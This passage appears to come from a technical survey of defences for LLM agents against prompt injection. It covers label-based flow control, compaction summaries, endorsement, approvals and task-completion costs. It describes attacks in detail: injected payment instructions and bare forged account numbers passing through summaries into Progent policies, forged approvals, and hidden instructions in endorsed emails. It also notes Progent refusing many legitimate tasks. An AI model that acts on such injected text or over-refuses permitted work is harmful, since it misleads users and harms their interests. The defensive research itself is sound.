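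This undermines defences that set the agent's permissions from the user's request. One such defence, Progent, has a model read the latest user message and write a policy listing the permitted tools and limits on their arguments. When Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, the agent completed the second of two tasks in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with 7 of 60 when a single policy was fixed at the start. But after compaction, the latest user message may be the summary, and Progent would then write the policy from that.

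The test used AgentDojo's banking tasks, and GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries. The tool results contained an instruction to pay an attacker, and in the next message the user only asked the agent to continue.

| What Progent read as the user's request | Policies that listed the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| The user's next message alone | 0 of 30 |
| The original request, repeated by the user | 0 of 30 |
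| The summary | 16 of 30 |
| The summary with the injected text removed | 0 of 16 |
| The user's next message, with the summary placed among the tool results | 0 of 28 |

Both the attacker's text and the summary's position were necessary. In a larger test, Progent gave almost no protection after compaction. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 runs with it and 33 without it.

Newer models are better at recognising injected instructions. In 19 of 20 live Claude Code sessions with Claude Opus 5.5, the summary still contained the attacker's account number, but the model had recorded the instruction as one it declined. The policies Progent generated from these summaries left the account out. In separate tests with GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, the summarising model flagged the injection in 219 of the 220 summaries that contained the attacker's account or address.

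An attacker can avoid these flags by giving no instruction. In another test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from the attacker, stated a different account number as fact. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 189 of 320. Neither model allowed the payment when it wrote the policy from the user's own messages instead. With policies written from the summary and GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the agent paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

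Leaving the account number out of the summary gives only partial protection. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the number, 78 would still have permitted the attacker's transfer, mostly because they didn't restrict the recipient. Fei and colleagues ran an agent 80 times under policies with this kind of gap, and in 26 runs it reread the hostile item and carried out the attack.

Text can therefore survive without gaining any authority, and it can gain authority without the agent acting on it. The main tests compare as follows:

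| Test | Text in the summary | Text gained the user's authority | Agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction, live Claude Code | 19 of 20 | none | not tested |
| Bare account number in a notice, live Claude Code | all or most | 4 of 5 | not tested |
| Forged approval, Codex's prompt | 9 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 9 |
| Forged approval, pi's prompt, long conversation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

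Here, text gains the user's authority if Progent's policy permits the attacker's payment or if the summary attributes the approval to the user. The Codex columns come from separate sets of runs.

### Why better summaries cannot solve the problem

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any program that sees only text, with no record of who wrote which part. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that the program accepts a value from a genuine record, such as a real landlord's notice, and let *p*ₐ be the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

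*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the texts the program receives in the two cases. It is 0 if genuine and forged records look the same and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.2, a program that accepts 90% of genuine notices must accept at least 70% of forged ones.

An instruction addressed to the model stands out because a genuine notice wouldn't contain one, but a wrong account number in an ordinary notice looks just like a correct one. A better summarising model or a more careful prompt therefore can't reliably tell wrong numbers from correct ones, and the program needs information about where the text came from.

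### Defences for compaction

Dabirsiaghi's simplest remedy is to escape any sender markers inside tool results, altering them so that they no longer work as markers. The program can also check the finished summary against the user's real messages, which it still has in memory. His version of this check caught 77% of the forged approvals and wrongly rejected 2% of legitimate content. He expects that an attacker who imitated the user's wording would evade it. He also recommends storing the source of each item in the summary and not presenting the summary as the user's.

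OpenAI made a change of this last kind on 15 October 2026 to Guardian, a reviewer in Codex that compares the agent's actions with what the user authorised. Guardian now attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested both versions by altering stored summaries to include a false request from the user to pay the attacker. The older version approved the payment in 5 of 33 attempts, and the newer one in none.

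Fei and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement called a witnessed-request gate. When a user message arrives, the program attaches a cryptographic tag that only it can produce. At compaction, it copies all the tagged messages word for word and signs the ordered list. Before Progent writes a policy, the gate checks that every message is genuine, in order and present. If any check fails, the agent gets an empty policy and can't call any tools. The check for missing messages prevents an attacker from hiding a user's message cancelling a payment.

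The agent still reads the summary, but Progent receives only the user's messages. In 40 attacked runs with the summary in the user's place, 7 attacks succeeded without the gate and none with it. Fei and colleagues also tried eight attacks on the gate itself, and none of the 608 attempts got a forged message through. A filter modelled on OpenAI's change did equally well while all the records stayed inside one program, but it accepted old user messages that an attacker had replayed through a file the agent could write to.

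None of these defences cleans the context. The gate protects the policy, but the model still chooses its actions with the attacker's text in its context. If the user doesn't specify the recipient, for example by asking the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives, the gate can't distinguish a real notice from a forged one.

CaMeL depends less on where the summary goes, because its policies use the labels on individual values. Its planner normally doesn't see tool results, but a summary in the user's message brings their contents into its context. After compaction, CaMeL completed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking runs. It never did so when Fei and colleagues removed the injected text or left out the summary.

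### Summaries that could end contamination

A summary can clear the *untrusted* state if the model that writes it receives only trusted messages. The program would start a separate model call with the user's messages and whatever else entered the context before the first untrusted read. Every input would then have the label T, and so would the summary. A fixed rule has to select the messages, because the contaminated model could leave out a cancellation and mislead the model in the next context using only genuine text. The method also fails if the user has pasted in an attacker's words.

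The simplest version skips the summary and copies the user's messages. Fei and colleagues tested this in the same 40 runs. With the gate in place, the agent completed 26 tasks from the user's messages alone, 19 when it also had the summary as a tool result, and 27 with the full, uncompacted conversation. After a second compaction, it completed 22. Discarding everything else lost few tasks here, but AgentDojo's tasks are short, and an agent can often fetch the same data again, which also brings the contamination back. One attack succeeded in these runs, as it had without compaction.

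The alternative is to let the contaminated model fill in a form with fixed choices, like the schemas for isolated branches, and have the deployment's policy explicitly treat the result as trusted. Zha and Wang propose a similar restriction for long-term memory, allowing entries in a fixed format to become trusted but not free-form summaries.

### Step 4 with a summary

Suppose Dana's assistant compacts its context at step 4 instead of resetting it. The model writes in its summary that Dana is free at two o'clock on Thursday, that a new customer has asked about prices, and that the message to the supplier is still unsent. The summary is accurate and contains no instruction from the email. But the model wrote it with the calendar and the email in its context, so both fluents stay true. When Dana then asks the assistant to tell the supplier about Monday, the monitor blocks the message, even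 though the message would use nothing from the summary.

Other choices at step 4 lead to different results at step 5:

| What the new context starts with | *untrusted* | *secret* | Message about Monday, if either check is enough | Message about Monday, if both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | false | false | allowed | allowed |
| A summary of the whole context | true | true | blocked | blocked |
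| A summary of Dana's request and calendar, written without the email | false | true | allowed | blocked |
| Dana's request, copied word for word | false | false | allowed | allowed |
| A form with the free hour and the type of enquiry, which the policy treats as trusted | false | true | allowed | blocked |

Copying Dana's request works under either rule but loses the free hour the assistant found in the calendar, so it would have to read the calendar again before proposing a meeting. The summary written without the email keeps the free hour. Where either check is enough, the assistant could use that summary to finish the job the monitor blocked at step 3.

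## Endorsement, declassification and approval of single calls

Some tasks depend on text that a reset would remove. If Dana wants her assistant to carry out a colleague's emailed instructions, it has to act on the email after reading it, which the trusted-action check forbids. Someone with authority can make an exception. Endorsement is an authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Its counterpart, declassification, lets more people read secret data. An approval lets one call run without changing any labels.

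### What each decision changes

Suppose the assistant has read Dana's calendar and is about to open the stranger's email. Dana could endorse the email before the assistant reads it, endorse the whole context afterwards, or approve only the message to the supplier. If passing either standard check is enough, the results are as follows:

| Dana's decision | *untrusted* | *secret* | Message to the supplier | Next message to the supplier |
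|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | true | blocked | blocked |
| Endorse the email before the assistant reads it | false | true | allowed | allowed |
| Endorse the whole context afterwards | false | true | allowed | allowed |
| Approve this one message | true | true | allowed | blocked |

Declassifying the calendar for the supplier would also allow both messages, because they would then pass the permitted-flow check. A deployment that requires both checks would need an endorsement and a declassification.

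Endorsing the email in advance needs no new rule for the fluent, because the email enters the context with the label T and doesn't count as an untrusted read. Endorsing the whole context adds a second terminating event:

*untrusted* = (¬*reset* ∧ ¬*endorse_context*) since *read_untrusted*.

An approval leaves this formula alone and uses a separate fluent, *approved*(*c*), for one exact call *c*. The approval makes it true, and running the call makes it false. The trusted-action check then lets *c* run if

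¬*untrusted* ∨ *approved*(*c*).

Endorsing the whole context is the riskiest choice, because it ends the contaminated state while the untrusted text is still in the context. Dana would have to vouch for everything untrusted that the assistant had read, and for the notes and lookups it may have influenced. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer this option in their agent, Prudentia, where an untrusted context stays untrusted for the rest of the session.

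### Ten tasks in one email

Prudentia keeps untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does, and can ask the user to endorse a variable when opening it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email listing ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve each of the ten calls.

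An endorsement generally requires one user decision, while approvals require one for each of the *k* consequential calls that follow. Prudentia instructs the model to request an endorsement if it expects *k* to be more than 1, and otherwise to read the text without one. When *k* is 1, both require one decision, but an approval is safer because the user sees the actual call instead of a text that might lead to it.

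With fewer approvals, the user has fewer chances to catch an attack. Suppose the email also contains an eleventh instruction, in small print, to send the payroll file to an outside address. With separate approvals, the user would see a request to send the file. After an endorsement, the context still counts as trusted, so the call passes the check and no request appears. The endorsement covers anything the email leads the agent to do, so the user can catch the attack only by spotting the instruction before endorsing the email.

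A program could also show the ten proposed calls together and let the user approve or reject them as a list. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products and research systems in which the user approves a whole plan like this. The user would then see the eleventh call, but this works only if the agent can write out all the calls before it makes the first.

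Endorsement can also waste the user's time. In one recorded run, a user asked Prudentia to summarise the day's appointments and find a password-reset link in a recent email. Both tasks required reading untrusted text, but afterwards the agent only had to answer the user, which needs no permission. It read the text without an endorsement and never interrupted the user. An agent that always asked for endorsement would have made the user vouch for the calendar entries and the email needlessly.

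However, the model has to predict *k* before it reads. If it opens an email without an endorsement and then finds ten tasks, the context is already untrusted and the user has to give ten approvals.

### Why Prudentia has no declassification

Kolluri and colleagues considered adding a matching option to Prudentia for declassifying secrets but decided against it. Whether it is appropriate to reveal private information often depends on the situation, and they argue that approving individual calls accounts for this better. Dana might be happy for the supplier to learn that she is free at two o'clock but not that she is seeing a doctor at three. If she declassified the calendar for the supplier, the assistant could send either fact in any later message. A request to approve one message can show her the recipient and the exact words.

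FlowSeal's requests for consent are a narrower form of declassification because they cover particular records and a particular recipient. But Shim and colleagues' definition is ambiguous because it limits the change to the approved records while also moving the recipient into the trusted group, to which the assistant may always write. An implementation that followed the second part literally would treat consent for one record as consent for all of them.

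### Rulings on a single call

In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues call the approval of one call a ruling. When a call fails a check that an exception could cover, the system proceeds as follows:

1. The monitor writes out the call in full, including its arguments.
2. An authority that the developers registered in advance examines this exact call. It can be a fixed rule, a person or a model, and its mandate limits what it may allow, for example which recipients.
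3. In a single step, the monitor records the ruling, uses it up and starts the tool.

The fluent *approved*(*c*) is therefore never true between steps. The agent needs a new ruling if it changes the recipient or sends the same message again. A ruling changes neither the context's label nor the log of completed effects. For example, an agent that has read an internal customer ticket might get a ruling that lets it email one person about the ticket, but it still can't file a public issue.

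Kravchenko and colleagues prove that nothing the model writes can forge a ruling or widen a mandate. A hijacked model can still propose a harmful call within the mandate, and the outcome then depends on the authority's answer. If the call succeeds, the log still records its effect, which can satisfy a rule about a later call.

### Sanitizers

A sanitizer is registered code that turns a restricted value into a cleaned copy with a less restrictive label. In one of APPA's test tasks, the agent must find the name of a new employee's "onboarding buddy" in a confidential personnel file and email it to the onboarding office without any other personal details. A sanitizer that redacts the file can produce a copy that the agent may use for this task.

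If the agent reads the original file first, its context takes on the file's restrictions, and cleaning a copy afterwards doesn't remove them. To avoid this, either the redactor has to clean the file before the agent reads it, or an isolated branch has to read the original and the redactor has to clean what the branch returns.

Unlike a ruling, a sanitizer changes a label, so its effect lasts as long as the cleaned value. Developers must also trust its code. If a redactor deletes names but leaves a job title that only one person holds, the redacted copy has the wrong label, and every later check will accept it.

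Garby and colleagues use a similar step for integrity. A quarantined model sorts an untrusted email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so that the agent can use it as the subject line of a reply. Whoever wrote the email can influence which category is chosen but can't write its text.

### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

An attacker may try to trigger an exception. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced a principle against this in 2001, called robust declassification. As *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) explains it, a program may disclose some secrets to attackers, but attackers must influence neither the decision to disclose nor the choice of what to disclose. If *D*(*s*, *a*) is what the program declassifies, given secrets and trusted inputs *s* and an attack *a*, then for any two attacks

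*D*(*s*, *a*₁) = *D*(*s*, *a*₂).

*The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) illustrates the principle with a password checker. Each answer reveals a little about the password by showing whether a guess was right. An attacker who can supply the guesses could eventually work out the whole password. In the robust version, the declassification has no effect if the guess is untrusted.

The equation is slightly too strict. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) describes inept attacks, which only make a program reveal less than it would have otherwise. Such attacks violate conditions like this one even though the program isn't insecure.

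Kolluri and colleagues argue that their either-check rule allows robust declassification because no outsider has influenced a call made in a trusted context. Endorsement weakens this argument. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) notes that endorsed data may legitimately influence later declassifications, and its definition constrains only the part of a run before the first endorsement.

If Dana endorses the stranger's email while her calendar is in the context, an instruction hidden in the email can make the assistant send the calendar to an attacker. The either-check rule allows the call because it passes the trusted-action check, so endorsing the email in effect declassifies the calendar. A deployment that required both checks would block the call.

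Garby and colleagues prove that in LLMbda, endorsing untrusted data can't cause a secret to reach a public output. The proof relies on keeping integrity and confidentiality separate. An endorsed value keeps its confidentiality label and picks up the label of whatever influenced the program's decision to endorse it. If a program endorses a file because of instructions in an untrusted email, the result is still untrusted. The either-check rule doesn't keep integrity and confidentiality separate, because it allows a secret to be released on the basis of a trusted label.

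The same principle applies to endorsement. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, describe an agent that operates a computer through its screen and can endorse a value without asking anyone. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. Asking a second model whether this is the right package would not be robust, because an attacker could choose a package name that contains an argument for itself. The agent instead works in two steps:

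1. A component that has not seen the value works out what to expect from trusted sources, such as the user's request, a contact book, a package registry or the planner's own knowledge.
2. Ordinary code compares the value with the expectation, and endorses it only if they match.

An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value they chose through it. Type restrictions are much weaker here, since a malicious repository's address has the same type as a genuine one. Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks with attacks of this kind. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, which completed 60.3% of the tasks. None succeeded against the protected agent, which completed 69.2%.

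Many values have no independent source to check against. If a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, often only the seller's description shows whether it does. Partly for this reason, the protected agent completed 49.5% of 99 ordinary web tasks, while the unprotected one completed 91.9%. The guarantee also depends on the chosen sources. Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as a reference because some values can't be checked anywhere else, even though any user can publish there.

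### When a person decides

A person approving a call can use knowledge that no label contains, but people who see many requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only incidents, they don't show how often approvals work.

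Users who approve actions automatically can still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code used automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. The experienced users may be supervising the work as a whole instead of each step.

Tying a person's decision to an exact call helps only if the person understands the call. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. An "always allow" button is another problem because it turns one decision into a standing permission.

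Attackers can also try to mislead the person approving a call. In Prudentia, label checks trigger approval requests, so hostile text can't suppress a request, but it might affect what the request shows. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker can't change, and leave the design to future work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a simpler precaution in its experiment, where requests describe the action without recommending approval.

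Prudentia's test results don't measure any of these problems. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every attack, so the absence of successful attacks isn't evidence of how real users would decide.

### When a detector or another model decides

Instead of asking a person to endorse each email, a program could run an injection detector on it and label it trusted if it passes. An attack that the detector missed could then do anything an endorsed email could, though nobody had looked at it. Garby and colleagues call such filtering an arms race that guarantees nothing, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that detectors have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

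A detector does no such harm if it can only add restrictions. For example, the program can discard emails the detector flags and keep the label U on the rest. Seip and colleagues follow this principle when a model helps decide which parts of a screen the planner may see. After reading the actual page, the model may withdraw trust from a region but not grant it.

FlowSeal's content checker, the separate model that answers "safe" or "blocked", does grant permission. Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". In probabilities,

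P(leak) ≤ P(the checker wrongly answers "safe" at least once).

The labels ensure that the checker sees every risky message, but they don't show how often the checker is wrong. The checker's main weakness is paraphrase. In one attack, the attacker emails the assistant an instruction to reply only "completed", while a shared page contains an instruction to write down the patient's details. With the consent instructions alone, this attack disclosed 43.8% of the sensitive items, and FlowSeal reduced that to 2.2%. Shim and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, an attack that would split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. They did not test prompt injection either, so the results don't show what happens if the proposed text contains an argument aimed at the checker.

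### What remains of the guarantee

If a fallible judge can grant exceptions, a proof about labels shows only that nothing forbidden happens unless the judge makes a mistake. A benchmark error rate doesn't show how likely a mistake is, because an attacker can search for cases the judge gets wrong.

Those who accept this have several replies. Shim and colleagues argue that their checker answers a much narrower question than the assistant does, outside the attacker's conversation, and that the assistant can't skip it. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a model acting as an authority may err, but its mandate limits what it can approve, and the log records which exception allowed each call. They call the result authorised and audited release, a weaker property than noninterference. Kolluri and colleagues note that many agents already ask people to approve consequential actions, so asking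 only when a label check fails reduces the burden on them.

Garby and colleagues add that some tasks are impossible without an exception. They let the model write endorsements into its program before it sees any outside data, so hostile text can't add one. Without endorsements, one model completed 30 of 48 banking runs instead of 36, and another completed 26 instead of 31. With endorsements available, the attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Refusing to endorse the file would have blocked both the attack and the payment the user wanted.

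These replies are more convincing for single calls than for labels. If a judge wrongly approves one payment, the agent makes one bad payment, and the next one is still checked. If the same judge wrongly endorses an email, every later call passes the trusted-action check until something else makes the context untrusted. A reset won't help if the agent has saved the email's contents under a trusted label.

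## What each approach costs in completed tasks and human approvals

When a call fails a label check, the agent has to do without it or get someone to approve it. Doing without the call can leave the user's task unfinished, and getting approval takes up a person's attention. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on AgentDojo, whose tasks fall into four suites: office work, travel, banking and Slack.

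### One label and many labels on the same tasks

In 2025, Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with the basic planner, which uses one label for the whole session. They used GPT-4o, which is now old, but few later tests have kept the tasks and policies the same while changing only how the labels work.

Each planner attempted each of 97 tasks five times. The policies were fairly lenient. A payment could go ahead if the model had chosen the payment tool in a trusted context, even if the payee's name came from untrusted text. An email could go out if it passed either of the standard checks, but a message containing an untrusted link failed the permitted-flow check. A policy that also required trusted arguments would have blocked more.

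| Suite (tasks) | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, session-wide label and checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (40) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel (20) | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking (16) | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack (21) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four suites | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
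| Average over all 97 tasks | 81.9% | 40.8% | 61.0% | 51.7% |

When the whole session shared one label, the checks halved the number of completed tasks. FIDES did better by 8 percentage points when suites are weighted equally and by 11 when tasks are.

In the travel suite the order is reversed. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data gets out, and in these tasks none does. The basic planner therefore completes no fewer tasks when its context becomes untrusted, and its rise from 70.0% to 73.0% is within the variation between runs. FIDES still has to plan around text hidden from it, and GPT-4o was not very good at this.

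Costa and colleagues tested security by pairing each task with every attack in its suite. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES when both ran without checks. With checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's own scorer still reported 18 successes against the basic planner (the printed total is 20, but the suites add up to 18) and 3 against FIDES. Some of these were tool calls that the policy had blocked. Others were calls that the policy allowed because they leaked nothing, such as adding an event without participants to the calendar, or attacks that only changed the wording of an answer.

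The unprotected planner completed an average of 84.3% of the user's tasks without attacks and 72.0% when attackers' instructions were present, while FIDES with checks stayed at about 50%.

### Blocked calls and mistakes with variables

FIDES completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent because hiding text makes planning harder and because the checks block some calls that the user wanted. Comparing the columns of the table roughly separates these two effects. Costa and colleagues also ran the tests with o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI.

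| Percentage points lost, average of the four suites | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Session-wide label: checks | 42.4 | 39.6 |
| FIDES: hiding text in variables | 23.7 | 6.4 |
| FIDES: checks | 10.6 | 16.8 |
| FIDES: total | 34.3 | 23.2 |

The better model made far fewer mistakes with variables. In the workspace suite, FIDES without checks completed 77.5% of tasks, compared with 70.0% for the basic planner. In the travel suite, FIDES with checks trailed the basic planner by 7 points, down from 32. But the checks reduced task completion by more than before, probably because the agent now got far enough in more tasks for a check to stop it.

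A better model does little to help when the policy forbids a call that the task requires. With a session-wide label and checks, the agent completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with either model, the equivalent of 6 out of 16. Many of the remaining tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Costa and colleagues examined FIDES's failures with GPT-4o and found that in most of them the policy blocked the agent as intended.

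Some tasks also count as completed even though the agent acted on partial information. In one, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed its planner the trusted amounts and dates but hid the untrusted descriptions. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. The context stayed trusted, so the check passed and the task counted as a success.

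### Counting approvals

These tests allowed no approvals, so a blocked call stayed blocked. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair. Papers compare a protected agent that can never ask for approval with an unprotected agent that can do anything, but many real agents ask the user before every consequential call. The unprotected agent's high score therefore includes tasks that, in real use, it could finish only with a person's permission.

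They propose two measures. Let *v*ᵢ be the number of calls in task *i* that fail a check and so need approval, and let *n* be the number of tasks. Then

approval load = sum of *v*ᵢ over the completed tasks,

completion at *k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks. It completes the first without help, completes the second after three approvals, and fails the third after asking for approval five times. Its approval load is 3. Its completion is one third at *k* = 0 and two thirds at *k* = 3.

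Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo. The unprotected agent asks about every consequential call. The basic planner with a session-wide label, FIDES and Prudentia ask only when a check fails. Prudentia also tells its model the labels and policies, has it plan before it opens a hidden variable, and lets it ask for an endorsement. The results with GPT-5 were as follows:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With no limit | Approval load |
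|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Session-wide label | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks without any human approvals as the unprotected agent did with unlimited approvals. If the tests covered all 97 tasks, Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, and the unprotected agent needed about three for every four tasks.

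The session-wide label does better here than in Costa and colleagues' comparison. It reduced approvals by about a fifth without reducing the number of tasks completed, because the first two agents act identically and differ only in when they ask for approval. FIDES needed about as many approvals as the session-wide label but completed more tasks. Many of its requests came from the 2.4% of tasks that needed more than four approvals each.

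Older models show a less consistent pattern. Each cell gives completion with no approvals, then the approval load:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 28.0%; 59.4 | 24.3%; 48.2 | 32.8%; 48.6 |
| Session-wide label | 38.4%; 39.4 | 35.5%; 32.4 | 42.5%; 34.6 |
| FIDES | 50.3%; 7.8 | 50.1%; 18.8 | 53.2%; 36.8 |
| Prudentia | 42.5%; 23.8 | 59.1%; 16.4 | 59.4%; 19.2 |

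With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures, although with unlimited approvals it completed 61.4% of tasks and FIDES completed 56.3%. Planning around a policy seems to need a model that reasons well. Kolluri and colleagues summarise the saving from the session-wide label and FIDES as a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, which is right for o3-mini, but with o4-mini the factor was only 1.3 to 1.4.

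Kolluri and colleagues also exclude requests made during failed tasks from the approval load, because a user would probably stop an agent that was making no progress. An agent that fails the hard tasks can therefore have a low load, which partly explains FIDES's 7.8 with GPT-4o. Kolluri and colleagues report that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting calls that failed the checks, so a real user would see at least some of the excluded requests. The printed formula counts only calls that fail a check, so the comparison with Prudentia is fair only if a request for endorsement counts as one of those calls.

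Whether an unprotected agent is the right baseline depends on what the user would otherwise do. If a company requires approval of every payment, the right comparison is how many tasks each agent completes without approvals, and by that measure labels save work. A user who has turned on automatic approval loses safety but no time by running an unprotected agent, so for that user the tasks that fail because of the checks are a real loss.

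### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of CaMeL's completion rate vary. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite 67% on AgentDojo from the original evaluation. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they cite a published figure of 53.6% with GPT-4o. In their own tests, the unprotected agent completed 83.0% of tasks.

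CaMeL completed a smaller share of tasks when other researchers reran it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and 4 succeeded against SecureClaw. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five newer models on the banking, Slack and travel suites. Completion ranged from 26.3% of tasks with GPT-4o mini to 52.6% with GPT-5.4 mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 40.4%, compared with 70.2% for the unprotected agent. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

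The setup explains some of this variation. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that both their evaluation and the original required adding the format of each tool's results to the tool descriptions. They consider this a small task that developers do once for each set of tools, but a rerun that omitted it would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

The policies account for another part of the lost tasks, as Zhou and colleagues' Slack tests showed, but switching them off to recover those tasks is unsafe. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in which a program for the user's request could itself carry out the attack. With MiMo-v2.5 and no policies, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded. Turning the policies on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks.

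### Tokens, money and delay

Hiding text also makes the agent call the model more often, for instance to question a quarantined model or to plan. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the cost from their logs. These are averages of the four suites with GPT-4o:

| | Session-wide label | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Cost per task, in US cents | 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

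The session-wide label adds no model calls, so the costs in its column are close to those of an unprotected agent. FIDES costs about three times as much and Prudentia about six times, though neither team tried to make its system efficient. Even so, Prudentia's cost of a few cents is small compared with the cost of a minute of someone's time. Kolluri and colleagues did not record running times, but they say the number of turns is a good guide to them.

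CaMeL's overhead is similar to FIDES's. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. The average task used 13,463 input tokens but the median task used 3,643, so a minority of tasks must account for most of the total. CaMeL took 8,417 seconds on attacked runs of the banking and Slack suites, compared with 3,348 for a defence that has a model rewrite each tool result.

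Token use grows when the planner has to foresee many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports token counts for 17 tasks on a computer desktop. CaMeL made the agent use 1.6 times as many input tokens and 35 times as many output tokens, because the planner had to write out every path the screen might require. The runs with CaMeL allowed up to five attempts at each task, which may inflate these ratios. A further check, meant to catch attackers who alter what the agent observes, raised the total cost from $5.40 to $11.57.

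A defence can also shorten running time by refusing tasks. Wang and colleagues found that an agent using Progent, which writes a policy from the user's request, took 21% less time than one with no defence because it refused many tasks early. It completed fewer than 30% of all tasks. Time per completed task would be a better measure.

### Which kinds of task lose most

Much of the difference between suites comes from their mix of tasks. Under the policies Costa and colleagues used, a perfect planner in FIDES could finish every task that has a fixed plan, whether or not the task needs a quarantined model to extract or summarise text.

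| Suite | Fixed plan | Fixed plan with extraction | Plan depends on content | Share with a fixed plan | FIDES with checks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 | 95% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 | 56% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 | 57% | 54.3% |

In banking and Slack, FIDES with o1 came about as close to this limit as it could, so a better model would complete few more tasks unless the policy changed. In Workspace, however, the unprotected agent completed only 70.0% of tasks, so many of the failures there are unrelated to security. Across all suites the limit is 77 of 97 tasks, or 79%, and Prudentia with GPT-5 completed 72.7% without approvals. The limit isn't strict, because an agent can finish some tasks whose plan depends on untrusted content if it makes no consequential call after reading that content.

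For tasks with a fixed plan, the main danger is that the planner contaminates its context by opening a variable needlessly. Without human approvals, Prudentia completed up to 25% more of these tasks than FIDES because it has to justify opening a variable first. In WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts comments or votes on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, every task has a fixed plan. An unprotected agent that asked about each consequential click needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and the site, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of runs. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack diverted it. It also completed more tasks than the unprotected agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site and tied in the other, because the injected text no longer distracted the planner.

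When the plan depends on untrusted content, the system must either block the call or have someone vouch for it, however the labels are arranged. Prudentia's requests for endorsement reduced the number of decisions on these tasks by a factor of up to 2.5, but some remained. Gathering sensitive tools in a few agents doesn't remove the problem either, as the simulation by Gregory and colleagues showed for secrets.

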